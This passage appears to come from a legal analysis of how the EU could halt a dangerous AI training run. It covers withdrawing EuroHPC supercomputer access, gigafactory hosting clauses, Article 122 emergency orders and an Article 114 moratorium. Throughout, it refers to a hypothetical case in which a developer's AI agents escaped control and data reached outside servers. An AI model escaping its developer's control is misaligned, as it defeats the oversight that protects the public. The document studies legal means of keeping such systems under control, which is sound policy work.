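The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. The Council set it up in 2018 under Article 187 TFEU, which allows the EU to create joint undertakings to carry out its research programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists EuroHPC's members as the EU (represented by the Commission), 37 states and three private members. The states include all 27 EU countries and some others, such as Norway and Turkey. The private members are industry associations.

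The Commission and the states sit on EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the private members can speak but not vote. The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC gives the Commission half of the votes and divides the other half among the states in a way that depends on the subject. When the Board sets the rules for using the supercomputers, each state has an equal vote. A decision on these rules needs the support of the Commission and at least half of the states, so neither side can change them alone.

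EuroHPC owns the largest machines and co-owns the mid-range ones with the countries that host them, but a *hosting entity*, usually a national research centre, operates each machine under a contract. The Jülich research centre runs JUPITER, for example, and the university consortium CINECA runs Leonardo in Italy. If EuroHPC wanted to remove a user, the host's staff would have to block the account.

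The EU receives computing time in proportion to what it has paid, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on the mid-range ones. The host country, or the group of countries that shared the cost, receives the rest and distributes it. Public researchers and small companies with innovative projects can generally use the EU's share for free if their applications pass expert review. Companies that want time for commercial purposes pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's share. The Board can also give time to projects it considers strategic, as it did for Destination Earth, which is building a digital model of the planet (EuroHPC JU, *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024*, 2024).

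### AI Factories and gigafactories

In June 2024 the Council extended EuroHPC's task to include *AI Factories*, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical support. The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and operating these supercomputers, as IEU Monitoring (2024) reported. EuroHPC had selected 13 AI Factories by April 2025 and added six more that October. The most powerful have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, according to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025).

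Some of the supercomputers do not exist yet. The Board approved a supplier for MIMER, the Swedish AI Factory's supercomputer, only in April 2026 (EuroHPC JU). It approved the call for tenders for PIAST, a Polish supercomputer, in November 2026.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) added the planned gigafactories, of about 100,000 processors each, to EuroHPC's rules in January 2026. A consortium, normally including private companies, will build and operate each one. The EU can pay up to 17% of the investment in the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs, so private investors can hold a clear majority.

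The selection of gigafactories has been slower than the Commission planned. It invited expressions of interest in April 2025 and meant to open the official call by the end of that year, but the regulation authorising the call entered into force only on 20 January 2026. Governments must commit their money before the call opens. The Board then chooses the consortia with advice from independent experts and a financial institution. No gigafactory seems to be running yet, so any power over them would matter only in the future.

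### How much could Brussels withdraw?

Each public funder of a gigafactory receives computing time in proportion to its investment. Suppose a gigafactory has 100,000 processors, and the EU and the host country each pay the full 17%. Each then receives the equivalent of 17,000 processors working all year, and the consortium has the other 66,000 to use or rent out.

The EU could withdraw only its own share of a gigafactory, equivalent to 17,000 processors, which is fewer than JUPITER's 24,000. If the host country agreed to withdraw its share too, the developer would lose access to a third of the gigafactory but could still rent the other two thirds from the consortium. The EU's shares in all five planned gigafactories would total the equivalent of 85,000 processors, which is less than one gigafactory.

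These figures are averages over a year. Depending on the contract, the EU might instead receive the whole machine for 17% of the year, or about 62 days. It could then lend all 100,000 processors to one project for several weeks, and withdrawing them would interrupt a much larger run.

The EU has almost as much computing capacity to withdraw from an AI Factory as from a machine four times its size. Its half of an AI Factory with 25,000 processors is 12,500. Its share of the larger machine is only about a third more processors than that, because private investors pay for most of the additional capacity.

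### Refusing, suspending and removing a user

| Step | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an application | EuroHPC after expert review; the Board approves the largest awards | Up to six months, but the applicant has no access meanwhile |
| Give the time to emergency work | EuroHPC's executive director, at the EU's request | No Board vote needed |
| Change the access rules | The Board | At one of at least two meetings a year, or an extraordinary one |
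| Block a user's account | The host | Within minutes, if the applicable rules allow it |
| Refuse to renew an allocation | The same bodies as for a new application | When the current allocation ends |

Refusing an application is the easiest of these. Applicants must be based in the EU or in a country associated with its research or digital programmes, though the Board can admit others, and reviewers then judge the project. Decisions take three weeks for small development projects and six months for the largest, known as Extreme Scale, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech host, IT4Innovations. Reviewers could reject a project as dangerous if the call made safety a criterion, but neither the 2021 articles on access nor the general duties that EuroHPC JU lists for AI Factory users mention such a criterion. Those duties are to acknowledge the use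 of the machine, help publicise the results and submit a report.

Stopping a project that has already received computing time is harder. The 2021 articles do not provide for suspending a user whose work has become dangerous. They leave access conditions to the Board, so a suspension would have to rest on those conditions, the terms of the call or the host's rules. CINECA's policy allows it to make "any reasonable change" at any time (CINECA, 2024), which would let it add a safety condition quickly. Other hosts have their own policies, so the same project might be easier to stop in one country than in another.

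Article 17(9) offers a faster but indirect route. If the EU considers a project essential for an emergency, or for its security and defence, the executive director must give that project direct access. In the hypothetical case, the Commission could request time for experts to analyse how the agents escaped, and the host might have to pause other jobs to make room. But because this route exists to help the emergency project, it would not justify clearing the whole machine if the experts needed only a tenth of it.

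Waiting for the allocation to end takes longest, because most allocations last 6 or 12 months. On the Slovenian supercomputer Vega, users may not run jobs after their project ends, but they have up to a month to transfer their data, according to IZUM's *EuroHPC access*. A developer that left in the ordinary way would therefore take its weights with it. To contain the model, officials would have to make the host block downloads as soon as the run stopped, and they would probably need a power under national law to keep the data.

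A user could contest a suspension in court. EuroHPC is an EU body, so the Court of Justice can review its decisions, and EuroHPC would have to explain why it was suspending a project it had approved. However, a developer that had received its computing time for free would probably have a weaker claim than a company ordered to stop using its own machines.

### What a gigafactory contract could add

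For gigafactories, the Board sets the conditions for the EU's computing time by a qualified majority of the member states plus the Commission, so Norway and Turkey have no vote. A separate public body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site, must approve some of the consortium's decisions in advance. These include contracts to give computing time to companies from outside the EU, if the contracts raise concerns about the EU's interests or security.

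This veto matters more than the EU's 17% share because it also covers time on the private partners' processors, so the public body could keep an American or Chinese developer out of the whole gigafactory. But it has no comparable veto over a European customer, and the regulation does not explicitly allow it to cancel a contract it has already approved.

The regulation leaves room for a broader power. EuroHPC must sign a hosting agreement for each gigafactory, and the agreement must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its interests and security. EuroHPC could use this clause to require the operator to suspend any customer, including one renting private capacity, if there was strong evidence that the customer was losing control of a model. The consortium would probably object that customers would go elsewhere, and point out that the regulation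 protects its operational autonomy. EuroHPC is in the best position to insist on such a requirement before it has paid. The Court of Justice would settle any later dispute about the agreement.

If EuroHPC could not obtain such a clause by contract, the Council could amend the regulation after consulting the Parliament, whose consent it does not need. The gigafactory amendment took six months, from 15 July 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission introduced Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation 2021/1173*. That is quick for an EU law but too slow for an emergency that has already begun. Article 187 concerns research programmes, so it could support conditions on EU-funded computers but probably not a rule for every data centre.

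### How this compares with a frontier training run

The EU now describes its public supercomputers more modestly. In April 2025 the Commission said that AI Factories with up to 25,000 processors played an "essential role" in training the current generation of models. By September, a draft of the gigafactory amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), described such machines as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models". The final text says "mainly" middle-range and omits the number of processors.

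Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 on its cluster of 200,000 chips. The most powerful AI Factory has an eighth as many chips, and the EU's share is half of that. The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work and the largest runs have probably grown since then. Still, a frontier developer is unlikely to be using the EU's share of an AI Factory for its main run, so Brussels probably could not stop that run by withdrawing its share.

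A developer with few other machines would be much more exposed. Under the January 2026 amendment, the EU can give free use of its share of time on AI Factories and gigafactories to European projects that develop open frontier models and win an EU-wide competition. EuroHPC could write safety checks into the competition's rules and make each stage of computing time depend on passing them. It would have to withhold the time before the developer released the model, because the amendment requires winners to make their models widely available and nobody can recall published weights.

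### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. It would also set up programmes to support European cloud and AI companies and would regulate how public bodies buy cloud services. The summary mentions no power to cut off a customer.

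The proposed rules for public buyers are mostly meant to keep customers from being cut off. They would create four levels of assurance for cloud services, and providers at the highest two would generally have to be free of foreign control. According to ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, Henna Virkkunen has said the aim is that no provider of critical services should hold a "kill switch". ICLE, a think tank that criticises the strictest levels, notes that the proposal does not directly bind private companies when they buy cloud services. A private developer renting machines for a training run would therefore be outside these rules.

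If the Act succeeded, it could make withholding the EU's public supercomputers less effective, because more private capacity would give developers more alternatives. The Parliament and the Council could amend the proposal, for example by requiring large data centres that receive fast permits to be able to disconnect a customer on an authority's order. Someone would then have to decide which authority could give that order and on what evidence.

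### The hypothetical case on public and private machines

The hypothetical developer rents computing time from a commercial operator in country B, so EuroHPC has none to take away. EuroHPC could reject the developer's future applications, but that would not interrupt the current run.

The result would be different if the machines in B belonged to an AI Factory. If the developer was using the EU's share, EuroHPC could ask the host to suspend the project under the access conditions, and the host could end the run the same day. If the developer was using B's share, B's government or its research centre would decide, and the Commission could only try to persuade them. In a gigafactory, a developer that rented from the private partners could carry on unless the hosting agreement let the operator suspend the project.

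Even after a successful suspension, the developer could move the copy of the weights it holds in country A to a private data centre without asking EuroHPC for anything.

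## Could the Council order a halt under Article 122?

EuroHPC can turn users away only from machines that the EU has helped to pay for. To stop an AI project on private machines, the EU would need a power over companies, and neither the AI Act nor the crisis regulations clearly provides one. However, Article 122 TFEU is an emergency power that lets the Council adopt binding measures without a vote in the Parliament. In 2022 the Council used it to cap the revenues of electricity producers and impose a levy on oil and gas companies.

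### Wording and procedure

Article 122(1) lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation". The only example in the text is a serious shortage of particular goods, especially energy. The Council must act "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". Article 122(2) covers only financial help for a state in difficulty, so a halt would have to rest on Article 122(1).

Only the Commission can propose a measure. The Council adopts it by qualified majority and needs unanimity to change the proposal against the Commission's wishes. So in the hypothetical case, neither country A nor country B could start the procedure, and the other member states could outvote both of them.

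An Article 122 measure needs no parent law, unlike an implementing act. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for the Parliament, explains that these measures rank alongside ordinary EU legislation, so judges cannot strike one down for departing from a law like the AI Act. A Council halt would therefore not be unlawful merely because the AI Act contains no power to stop a training run.

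### The conditions

Article 122 is loosely worded, and most of the conditions for using it come from court rulings and from the opinions of the EU institutions' own lawyers, who disagree on several points.

Article 122(1) does not mention an emergency, but the Council's lawyers concluded in 2020 that it requires one because Article 122(2) clearly does. They also treated the first paragraph's example of severe supply difficulties as an indication of how bad the economic situation must be. Merijn Chamon, who studied the article for the European Parliament in 2023, thought this reading went beyond the text.

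Article 122 is in the treaty's chapter on economic policy, so the Council's lawyers also hold that the measures must be economic in nature. Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley read it more broadly in *EU Emergency*. According to Mańko, they would include non-economic measures that have significant economic consequences. Under that reading, almost any large safety measure could qualify. Daniel Calleja headed the Commission's legal service when they wrote, but they gave only their personal views.

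The reference to solidarity also requires the Council to weigh the interests of all the member states. In a 2021 ruling on the OPAL gas pipeline, the Court of Justice treated energy solidarity as a binding principle. *Crisis as Legal Catalyst* describes the resulting duty on EU institutions and governments to consider other states' energy security when they use their own powers.

Finally, the effects must be temporary and, as with every EU measure, proportionate. The time limit comes from a 1973 case about charges on food imports during a currency crisis. The Court accepted that the Council could use the predecessor of Article 122 because the EU's farm rules offered no adequate way to react urgently, but only until the Council could act under the proper article.

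### What the Council has used it for

By 2010 the Council had adopted 137 measures under the original 1957 version of the article, mostly on everyday economic and farming matters. It then rarely used the article until the pandemic. The measures since 2022 are the most useful precedents for a halt.

| Measure | What it required | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Gas demand, August 2022 | A 15% cut over the winter, voluntary unless the Council declared an alert | Governments, which chose how to save |
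| Electricity demand, October 2022 | A 5% cut in consumption at peak hours | Governments, which chose how to save |
| Revenue cap, October 2022 | No more than €180 per megawatt-hour for wind, solar, nuclear and some other producers | Electricity companies |
| Solidarity levy, October 2022 | At least 33% of exceptional profits | Oil, gas, coal and refinery companies |
| Gas price limit, December 2022 | Refusal of orders above a set price, if prices rose far enough | Gas exchanges and traders |
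| SAFE, May 2025 | Nothing compulsory; up to €150 billion in defence loans | Governments that wanted to borrow |
| Russian assets, December 2025 | No transfer of the Russian central bank's frozen assets back to Russia | Banks and depositories |

The two savings targets applied to governments, not companies. A government could meet them by turning down the heating in public buildings, and the Council never declared the alert that would have made the gas target compulsory. The levy and the revenue cap did apply to companies, though national authorities collected the money. Germany collected almost €2 billion from the levy for 2022 and about €465 million for 2023, according to taz's *Klage von Energiekonzernen*.

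The ban on returning Russian assets is the closest of these measures to a halt, because it forbids private companies to do something they would otherwise be free or even obliged to do. It covers roughly €210 billion, most of it held by Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Before the ban, the freeze depended on sanctions that the governments had to renew unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the switch to Article 122 but were outvoted. The Council argued that returning the money would help Russia continue a war that was already damaging Europe's economy. The ban has no fixed end date and will end only after certain events, such as the end of the war.

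Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a trend in which the EU has extended its emergency powers from the pandemic to energy and then to security and defence. Using them to halt AI training would extend them further, but the Court has not yet approved their use for security and defence.

### What the courts have said

In *Pringle* (2012), a challenge by an Irish member of parliament to the eurozone's rescue fund, the Court of Justice held that Article 122(1) cannot be the legal basis for financial help to states. The Court has therefore set limits on the article, but the ruling gives little guidance on orders to companies.

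The levy cases are more relevant. Companies in Belgium, Ireland and Italy challenged their countries' versions of the levy, and judges there asked the Court of Justice whether the EU regulation was valid. On 22 October 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised that it was, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). He called the levy an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure. Tax laws normally need unanimity, but he thought a qualified majority was enough because the levy did not harmonise taxes. He also rejected the companies' argument that the levy violated their property rights and freedom to do business, since it was temporary and applied only to extraordinary profits, as Infobae's *El Abogado General de la UE avala el impuesto a los beneficios* (2026) reported. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

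If they agree with him, the Council will have firm authority to impose temporary burdens on private companies under Article 122. A halt would still be a much heavier burden than the levy, which left an oil company with all its normal profits and two thirds of its exceptional ones. The company could also go on drilling.

The Parliament's case against SAFE, C-560/25, concerns how far the article extends beyond economic emergencies. Its legal affairs committee voted to sue by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions, Eunews (2025) reported, and the Parliament brought the action on 20 August 2025, according to Finabel (2026), a research centre on European land forces. The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) sets out two pleas:

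- SAFE pursues industrial policy in the defence sector, so the Council should have used Article 173 TFEU, under which the Parliament has a vote.
- The Council did not adequately explain why it chose Article 122.

The Council had until 7 November 2025 to file its defence. The defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told Eunews that the Commission considers Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis". Neither an Advocate General's opinion nor a judgment seems to have appeared by December 2026.

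Romano reports in *Rearmament, why the EU Parliament rejects the path chosen by the Commission* that the Parliament's lawyers also argued that Article 122 was written for energy problems. That reading seems too narrow, because the treaty mentions energy only as an example. The argument about industrial policy is stronger. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The European Parliament's challenge to SAFE* places SAFE somewhere between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy, and the EU can grant SAFE loans until 2030, which is a long time for an emergency measure.

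### The best case for a halt

None of these measures dealt with AI safety, so the arguments for and against a halt are inferences from them and not settled law.

The energy savings of 2022 could perhaps serve as a precedent for limiting the compute that any one training run may use for three months, but only if AI companies' demand were depriving other users of electricity or machines. The purpose of the limit would then be to share out supplies. When the Council made whole countries use less electricity for a winter, electricity was scarce, and what one factory saved was available to a hospital. Compute is not scarce in that sense, so ending a training run would not relieve any shortage.

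The limit on gas prices and the ban on returning Russian assets are better precedents. In both, the Council prohibited a transaction because it could harm the economy, and in the Russian case the harm came from a security threat. A regulation on AI could likewise forbid companies to continue certain training runs because a model outside its developer's control could disable payment systems, power grids or factories in many member states at once.

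Supporters could add that the Council can act before any damage occurs. Mańko cites a German commentary on the treaty that describes Article 122(1) as a tool for preventing crises as well as mitigating them, and says it covers an economic situation that merely risks becoming problematic. The Court of Justice held in 1972 that the Council has wide discretion in choosing measures.

The 1973 ruling also supports using Article 122. The AI Act, like the farm rules of that time, has no adequate tool for an urgent case, at least while a model is still in training. The Council could therefore argue that it was filling a gap until the EU could pass an ordinary law. It could also make a plausible argument from solidarity, since a training run in country B could harm people in all 27 countries, while B alone would lose the investment if it stopped the run.

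### The best case against

Opponents would say that the danger is one of safety, whatever the economic consequences. On 12 November 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed seven Polish actions against EU climate laws. Poland had argued that the Council should have adopted the laws unanimously, partly because of their effect on its energy supply. The Court replied in *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026) that the choice of legal basis depends on objective factors such as a measure's aim and content, and not on its likely effects, because any assessment of those is speculative.

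The ruling was not about Article 122, but its principle applies to every legal basis. It counts against the generous reading by Calleja and his co-authors, under which economic consequences may be enough to use the article. The Council could write economic protection into the regulation as its aim, but the judges would look at the content. A regulation that stopped runs until experts had tested the models would look like a safety law, which the EU normally makes under its internal market power, with the Parliament's vote.

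This is similar to the Parliament's complaint about SAFE. The Council's own lawyers accept that Article 122 must not be used to get around the treaty's normal procedures. In an emergency the Council can reply that those procedures are too slow, but by now the Commission has been discussing loss of control for months. If the Commission proposed no ordinary law in that time, judges might be less inclined to accept that Article 122 was the only choice.

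The other objection is that national security is each country's own responsibility. A government that wanted the run to continue could raise it if the Council said it was protecting Europe from attacks by AI agents. According to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*, the Advocate General in the Estonian Huawei case wrote that it is not for the EU to decide what a country's security requires or how to protect it. Mondaq also reports that several governments have already questioned the EU's competence over a proposed cybersecurity law that would let the Commission exclude risky suppliers.

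This objection seems weaker than the one about safety. The EU regulates many things that also matter for security, and the Russian assets regulation shows that a large majority of governments will accept an economic measure with a security motive. But the objection still leaves the Council little room to justify a halt, because stressing attacks would strengthen it, while stressing the model's defects would make the measure look more like product safety law.

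### The hypothetical case

In the hypothetical case, a Council order to halt the project would probably be unlawful. Some data has reached outside servers, but no company has lost supplies and no market has reacted, so there is hardly an "economic situation" to address. The Commission would have to rely entirely on a forecast, and the developer would answer that it had fixed the fault.

The case for a halt would be much stronger if agents of the same type had already shut down banks or ports in several countries. The Council could then order everyone training models with the same fault to stop for three months, on the ground that another failure would worsen an existing economic crisis. A ban on all large training runs would still be hard to defend, because it would also stop developers whose models had not shown the fault.

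Even an unlawful halt could achieve its purpose, because a three-month halt would probably expire before a court ruled on it. A lawsuit does not by itself suspend an EU measure, and the SAFE loans were continuing more than a year after the Parliament sued over them. The developer could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order provisionally, but the judges rarely agree when the loss is only financial, because damages can compensate for it later. Governments therefore have some incentive to use Article 122 on weak grounds, although the EU might have to pay the developer afterwards.

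If the data centre's operator ignored the regulation, the Council would depend on country B to enforce it, and country B's government might be slow to do so after being outvoted.

### Preparing a power in advance

The Council could adopt a standing framework under Article 122 in advance and activate it only in an emergency. It has adopted two such frameworks, a 2016 regulation on emergency aid within the EU and a 2022 regulation on supplies of vaccines, medicines and medical equipment in a health emergency. A hypothetical equivalent for AI could specify the evidence required for a halt, the companies covered and the longest halt permitted.

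Calleja and his co-authors think such frameworks are lawful if each activation is temporary. Other scholars, writing about the EU's pandemic recovery fund, think permanent mechanisms stretch the article too far. A framework for AI would face an extra difficulty because the Council would adopt it in calm conditions, when it could hardly claim there was no time to pass an ordinary law.

### Proposals to rewrite the clause

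The Parliament has been trying to limit the use of Article 122 since the pandemic. In a July 2023 resolution, it asked the Commission and the Council to use the article less and to give MEPs a vote on emergency measures. It also wanted the right to propose such measures. Since July 2024, its own rules have provided for inviting the Commission's president to explain any planned use of Article 122, and for its legal affairs committee to check the choice of that article. The Commission can decline the invitation without breaking EU law.

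A 2020 declaration by the three institutions gives the Parliament somewhat more influence, but only over measures that could cost the EU budget appreciable sums. Talks under the declaration can take up to two months. An order to stop training would cost the EU little unless it included compensation, so the declaration would rarely apply.

In November 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed amending the treaties. Under its draft, the Parliament and the Council could together give the Commission extraordinary powers in an emergency. This would suit an AI halt better than Article 122 does, because it would not require an economic situation. The Commission could act against a dangerous model before there was any economic damage, with a mandate from directly elected members. But a vote in the Parliament would take extra time, and governments that consider AI a matter of national security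 would probably insist on exempting it.

The leaders of the member states would first have to decide whether to call a convention on the amendments, and they do not seem to have done so. After that, all 27 governments would have to agree on a text, and every member state would have to ratify it.

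## Could an ordinary EU law impose a moratorium?

An ordinary EU law would avoid the main weaknesses of an Article 122 measure, because the Parliament votes on it and it doesn't require an economic crisis. It would still need a basis in the treaties, most obviously Article 114 TFEU, the internal market power on which the AI Act mainly rests. Article 114 lets the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council harmonise national laws to make the internal market work better. It is not a general power to ban dangerous things, so a moratorium would have to address the market as well as safety.

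### Where the power ends

In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which had voted against the directive, challenged it at the Court of Justice of the European Union and won. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000) is still the starting point for any argument about Article 114. A law based on the article must genuinely aim to improve the internal market. It can remove obstacles to trade, prevent future ones if they are likely, or remove distortions of competition if they are "appreciable". Differences between national laws and an "abstract risk" of obstacles are not enough.

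The Court found that the EU could have banned tobacco advertisements in newspapers and magazines to keep the press circulating freely, because these publications cross borders and more and more countries were restricting such advertisements. But banning tobacco advertising on posters, in cinemas and on café ashtrays did not make trade easier. The directive also let states adopt stricter rules and did not guarantee that products complying with it could be sold everywhere. On competition, the Court accepted that sports events were moving to countries that still allowed tobacco sponsorship. That could have justified banning some sponsorship, but not a ban on all tobacco advertising.

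Germany had also argued that the directive was really about health, a field in which the treaty forbids the EU to harmonise national laws. The Court answered that health may be a decisive factor in an internal market law if the law meets the conditions of Article 114. Legislators then wrote a narrower directive on tobacco advertising, and in December 2006 the European Court of Justice (2006) dismissed Germany's challenge to it.

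### Restrictions that survived

The Court has since upheld much harsher laws. *Swedish Match* (2004) concerned snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, which the EU has banned everywhere except Sweden. When the EU first banned such products in 1992, two member states had already done so and a third had passed a ban that was not yet in force. The Court held that these differences between national laws justified using the internal market power, and that a measure under that power may ban the sale of a product provisionally or permanently. It also allowed the EU to ban snus while leaving cigarettes legal, because snus was new to most of the market.

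In *Vodafone* (2010) the Court upheld EU caps on the price of using a mobile phone abroad. No country had yet capped retail roaming prices, but consumers and politicians were pressing governments to do so, and national regulators could not control what foreign networks charged. The Court thought countries were likely to set different caps. It also took into account that the EU's caps were temporary.

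The most useful precedent for AI is the firearms case of 2019. After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, the EU tightened its 1991 directive on guns and banned civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic argued that the ban was meant to prevent crime and removed no obstacle to trade. The Court replied that once the EU has harmonised a subject, legislators may adapt the law to new risks. It said judges should therefore assess the amended law as a whole rather than ask whether each new ban helps trade by itself. The Court also excused the Commission for not carrying out a formal impact assessment, because the legislators had enough information and reason to act quickly.

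### The short-selling case

These laws applied to everyone in a market. In 2012 the EU went further and gave one of its own agencies an emergency power to forbid trades. After the financial crisis, the Parliament and the Council adopted common rules on short selling, which means selling shares without owning them in the hope of buying them more cheaply later. Heavy short selling can speed up a collapse in prices. Article 28 of the regulation lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or prohibit short selling in the member states, and its orders override earlier measures by national authorities.

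The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul Article 28, arguing that it gave an agency too much political discretion and that Article 114 allows general rules but not decisions about individuals. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen largely agreed. In his view, the power went beyond harmonisation because ESMA would act precisely when it disagreed with a national authority, replacing national decisions instead of bringing them closer together (*Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013).

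The Court rejected all the British arguments in January 2014. On Article 114, it held that harmonising general rules is sometimes not enough to keep a market united, so legislators may provide for measures on a particular product or class of products and, if necessary, individual measures. *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (European Law Blog, 2014) sets out this reasoning. The Court had accepted something similar in 1994, when it upheld the Commission's power to require governments to act against a dangerous consumer product.

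On the question of discretion, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the limits in Article 28, which its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists in detail. The right-hand column below shows how each limit might look in a hypothetical AI law.

| Limit on ESMA | Hypothetical equivalent for an AI halt |
|---|---|
| A threat to the financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system | Evidence that a developer is losing control of a model that could disrupt markets or essential services |
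| Cross-border implications | The developer, the machines or the likely victims are in more than one member state |
| No national authority has acted, or its measures have not dealt with the threat | No government has stopped the run, or a copy of the model is still running elsewhere |
| No incentive for traders to move to a laxer country, and no disproportionate harm to the market | The order covers all copies, and officials have considered disconnecting the machines first |
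| Consult the board that monitors risks to the financial system, and notify national authorities | Consult the AI Act's scientific panel, and notify the governments concerned |
| Review at least every three months | The same |
| The Commission can define in advance what counts as a threat | The Commission lists qualifying events, such as an escape from a test environment |

Lawyers drew different lessons from the judgment. Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* found "unequivocal support" in it for an expansive view of the EU's powers. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) pointed out that the Court had to stress how narrow ESMA's power was. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented the United Kingdom, so they had some reason to minimise the defeat, but the point is sound. An AI law that let the Commission stop any project it considered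 dangerous would get little support from this case.

ESMA has used the power cautiously. When markets fell in March 2020, it only lowered the size at which investors had to report short positions, and left bans to national authorities. It has been bolder under a separate financial law, also based on Article 114. From July 2018 it banned the sale of binary options, a form of bet on prices, to ordinary investors throughout the EU. It renewed the ban every three months for a year.

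### An outline moratorium

No EU institution seems to have drafted a moratorium on AI training, so the outline here is hypothetical. It would take the form of a regulation with six main rules:

1. For six months, nobody may train a model in the EU using more than 10^27 computing operations.
2. A developer may continue if independent experts confirm that its safeguards work.
3. During the pause, nobody may sell a model in the EU that was trained abroad above the threshold after the pause began.
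4. Member states may not forbid smaller training runs because of the risks of advanced AI.
5. The Commission may order a developer or a data centre's operator to stop a run that breaks the rules, and national authorities carry out the order.
6. The regulation does not apply to models trained only for military or national security purposes.

The threshold is a hundred times the one at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Dozens of models already exceed the Act's threshold, so a pause that used it would cover many models besides the most advanced ones.

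#### Is training part of the market?

Most developers rent at least some of their machines, so a developer would be partly wrong to say that training is research inside a company and that nothing is bought or sold until the model is released. A company that trains a model on its own chips is still making a product it intends to sell. In 1991 the Court held that the internal market power was the right basis for a directive on waste from factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, because differing national rules led to different production costs.

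The EU has also used Article 114 to regulate research. A 2010 directive requires permission for experiments on animals, including experiments with no commercial purpose, and almost completely bans the use of great apes. The 2014 regulation on clinical trials, which rests partly on Article 114, lets national authorities suspend a trial of a medicine that is not yet on sale. A rule on training models would therefore have precedents in internal market laws that regulate research.

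The limits on the EU's research competence probably would not be much of an obstacle to a moratorium. The treaty lets the EU run research programmes as long as this does not prevent member states from running their own. In the tobacco case, the Court said the EU may not use other treaty articles to get around an express ban on harmonisation. The treaty contains such a ban for health and space policy, but not for research in general. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of scientific research, and judges would weigh that freedom when assessing whether the moratorium went too far.

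#### Do diverging national pauses exist?

The weakest point in the case for such a law is currently that no member state seems to have paused large training runs or published a bill to do so. The Commission could argue that governments will react differently after the next serious incident, but without evidence this looks like the abstract risk that the Court rejected in the tobacco case. If two or three governments had already adopted pauses of different lengths, the situation would resemble the snus case.

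The AI Act complicates this argument. If Smuha is right about how broadly it bars national restrictions on AI, no member state can lawfully impose its own pause, and a new law would have no differences between national rules to remove. The Commission would have to argue that the Act leaves the regulation of training to member states, which is also the better reading.

Amending the AI Act seems safer than passing a separate regulation. Under the firearms ruling, the legislators could say that they had already harmonised the rules on AI and were now adapting them to a danger that had become clearer. They would have to change the article that excludes research and development before release. An opponent would object that the EU cannot adapt rules to cover training if it deliberately left training out. That objection has some force, but the Act already makes companies report planned training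 runs above its threshold, so it does not leave training out entirely.

#### Does a ban still serve the market?

A law that stops an activity everywhere does not obviously help anyone trade in it, but that need not invalidate the law, since in the snus case the Court accepted a ban that ended nearly all trade in the product. Under the tobacco advertising case, the law also needs something like the outline's fourth rule, which guarantees that smaller runs can go ahead in every member state. National governments might dislike this rule because they could no longer stop a smaller project for the reasons behind the moratorium, unless they could rely on their national security powers.

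Legislators could also argue that differing national rules would distort competition. If one country paused training and its neighbour did not, developers would move their training runs, much as organisers moved sports events to countries that allowed tobacco sponsorship. A developer that could not move would pay for idle machines while its rivals kept training. These differences resemble those in production costs in the titanium dioxide case. They would be easier to call appreciable than the advantages of advertising agencies in permissive countries, which the Court dismissed as remote.

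A run on a company's own machines for its own use might still not affect trade, like the advertising on café ashtrays. But under the tobacco judgment, a law may also cover such activities if that is necessary to stop people evading the rest of the ban. This exception would probably apply, because a developer could easily call a run internal and sell the model later.

The third rule has the strongest legal basis because, like the snus ban, it restricts the sale of a product across borders. It would prevent foreign developers from selling Europeans models trained abroad during the pause, while European developers had to wait. European companies and hospitals would have to do without the newest foreign models for some months, but they could keep using older ones.

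#### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Under the principle of *subsidiarity*, the EU may use a shared competence only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal, and if they cast a third of the available votes against it, the Commission must review it. The Court seems never to have annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. It would be unlikely to annul a moratorium, because a run stopped in one country can continue in another, and an escaped model can cause damage in both.

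Proportionality is a more serious test, though the judges allow the legislators wide discretion and normally intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The six-month limit would help, as the time limit on the roaming caps did. The threshold is harder to defend, because the amount of computing used to train a model is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether the developer can control it. The rule would let a careless developer continue just below 10^27 operations while stopping a careful one just above. The second rule, which lets a developer continue after outside experts have approved its safeguards, partly meets this objection, but it would work only if there were enough qualified experts.

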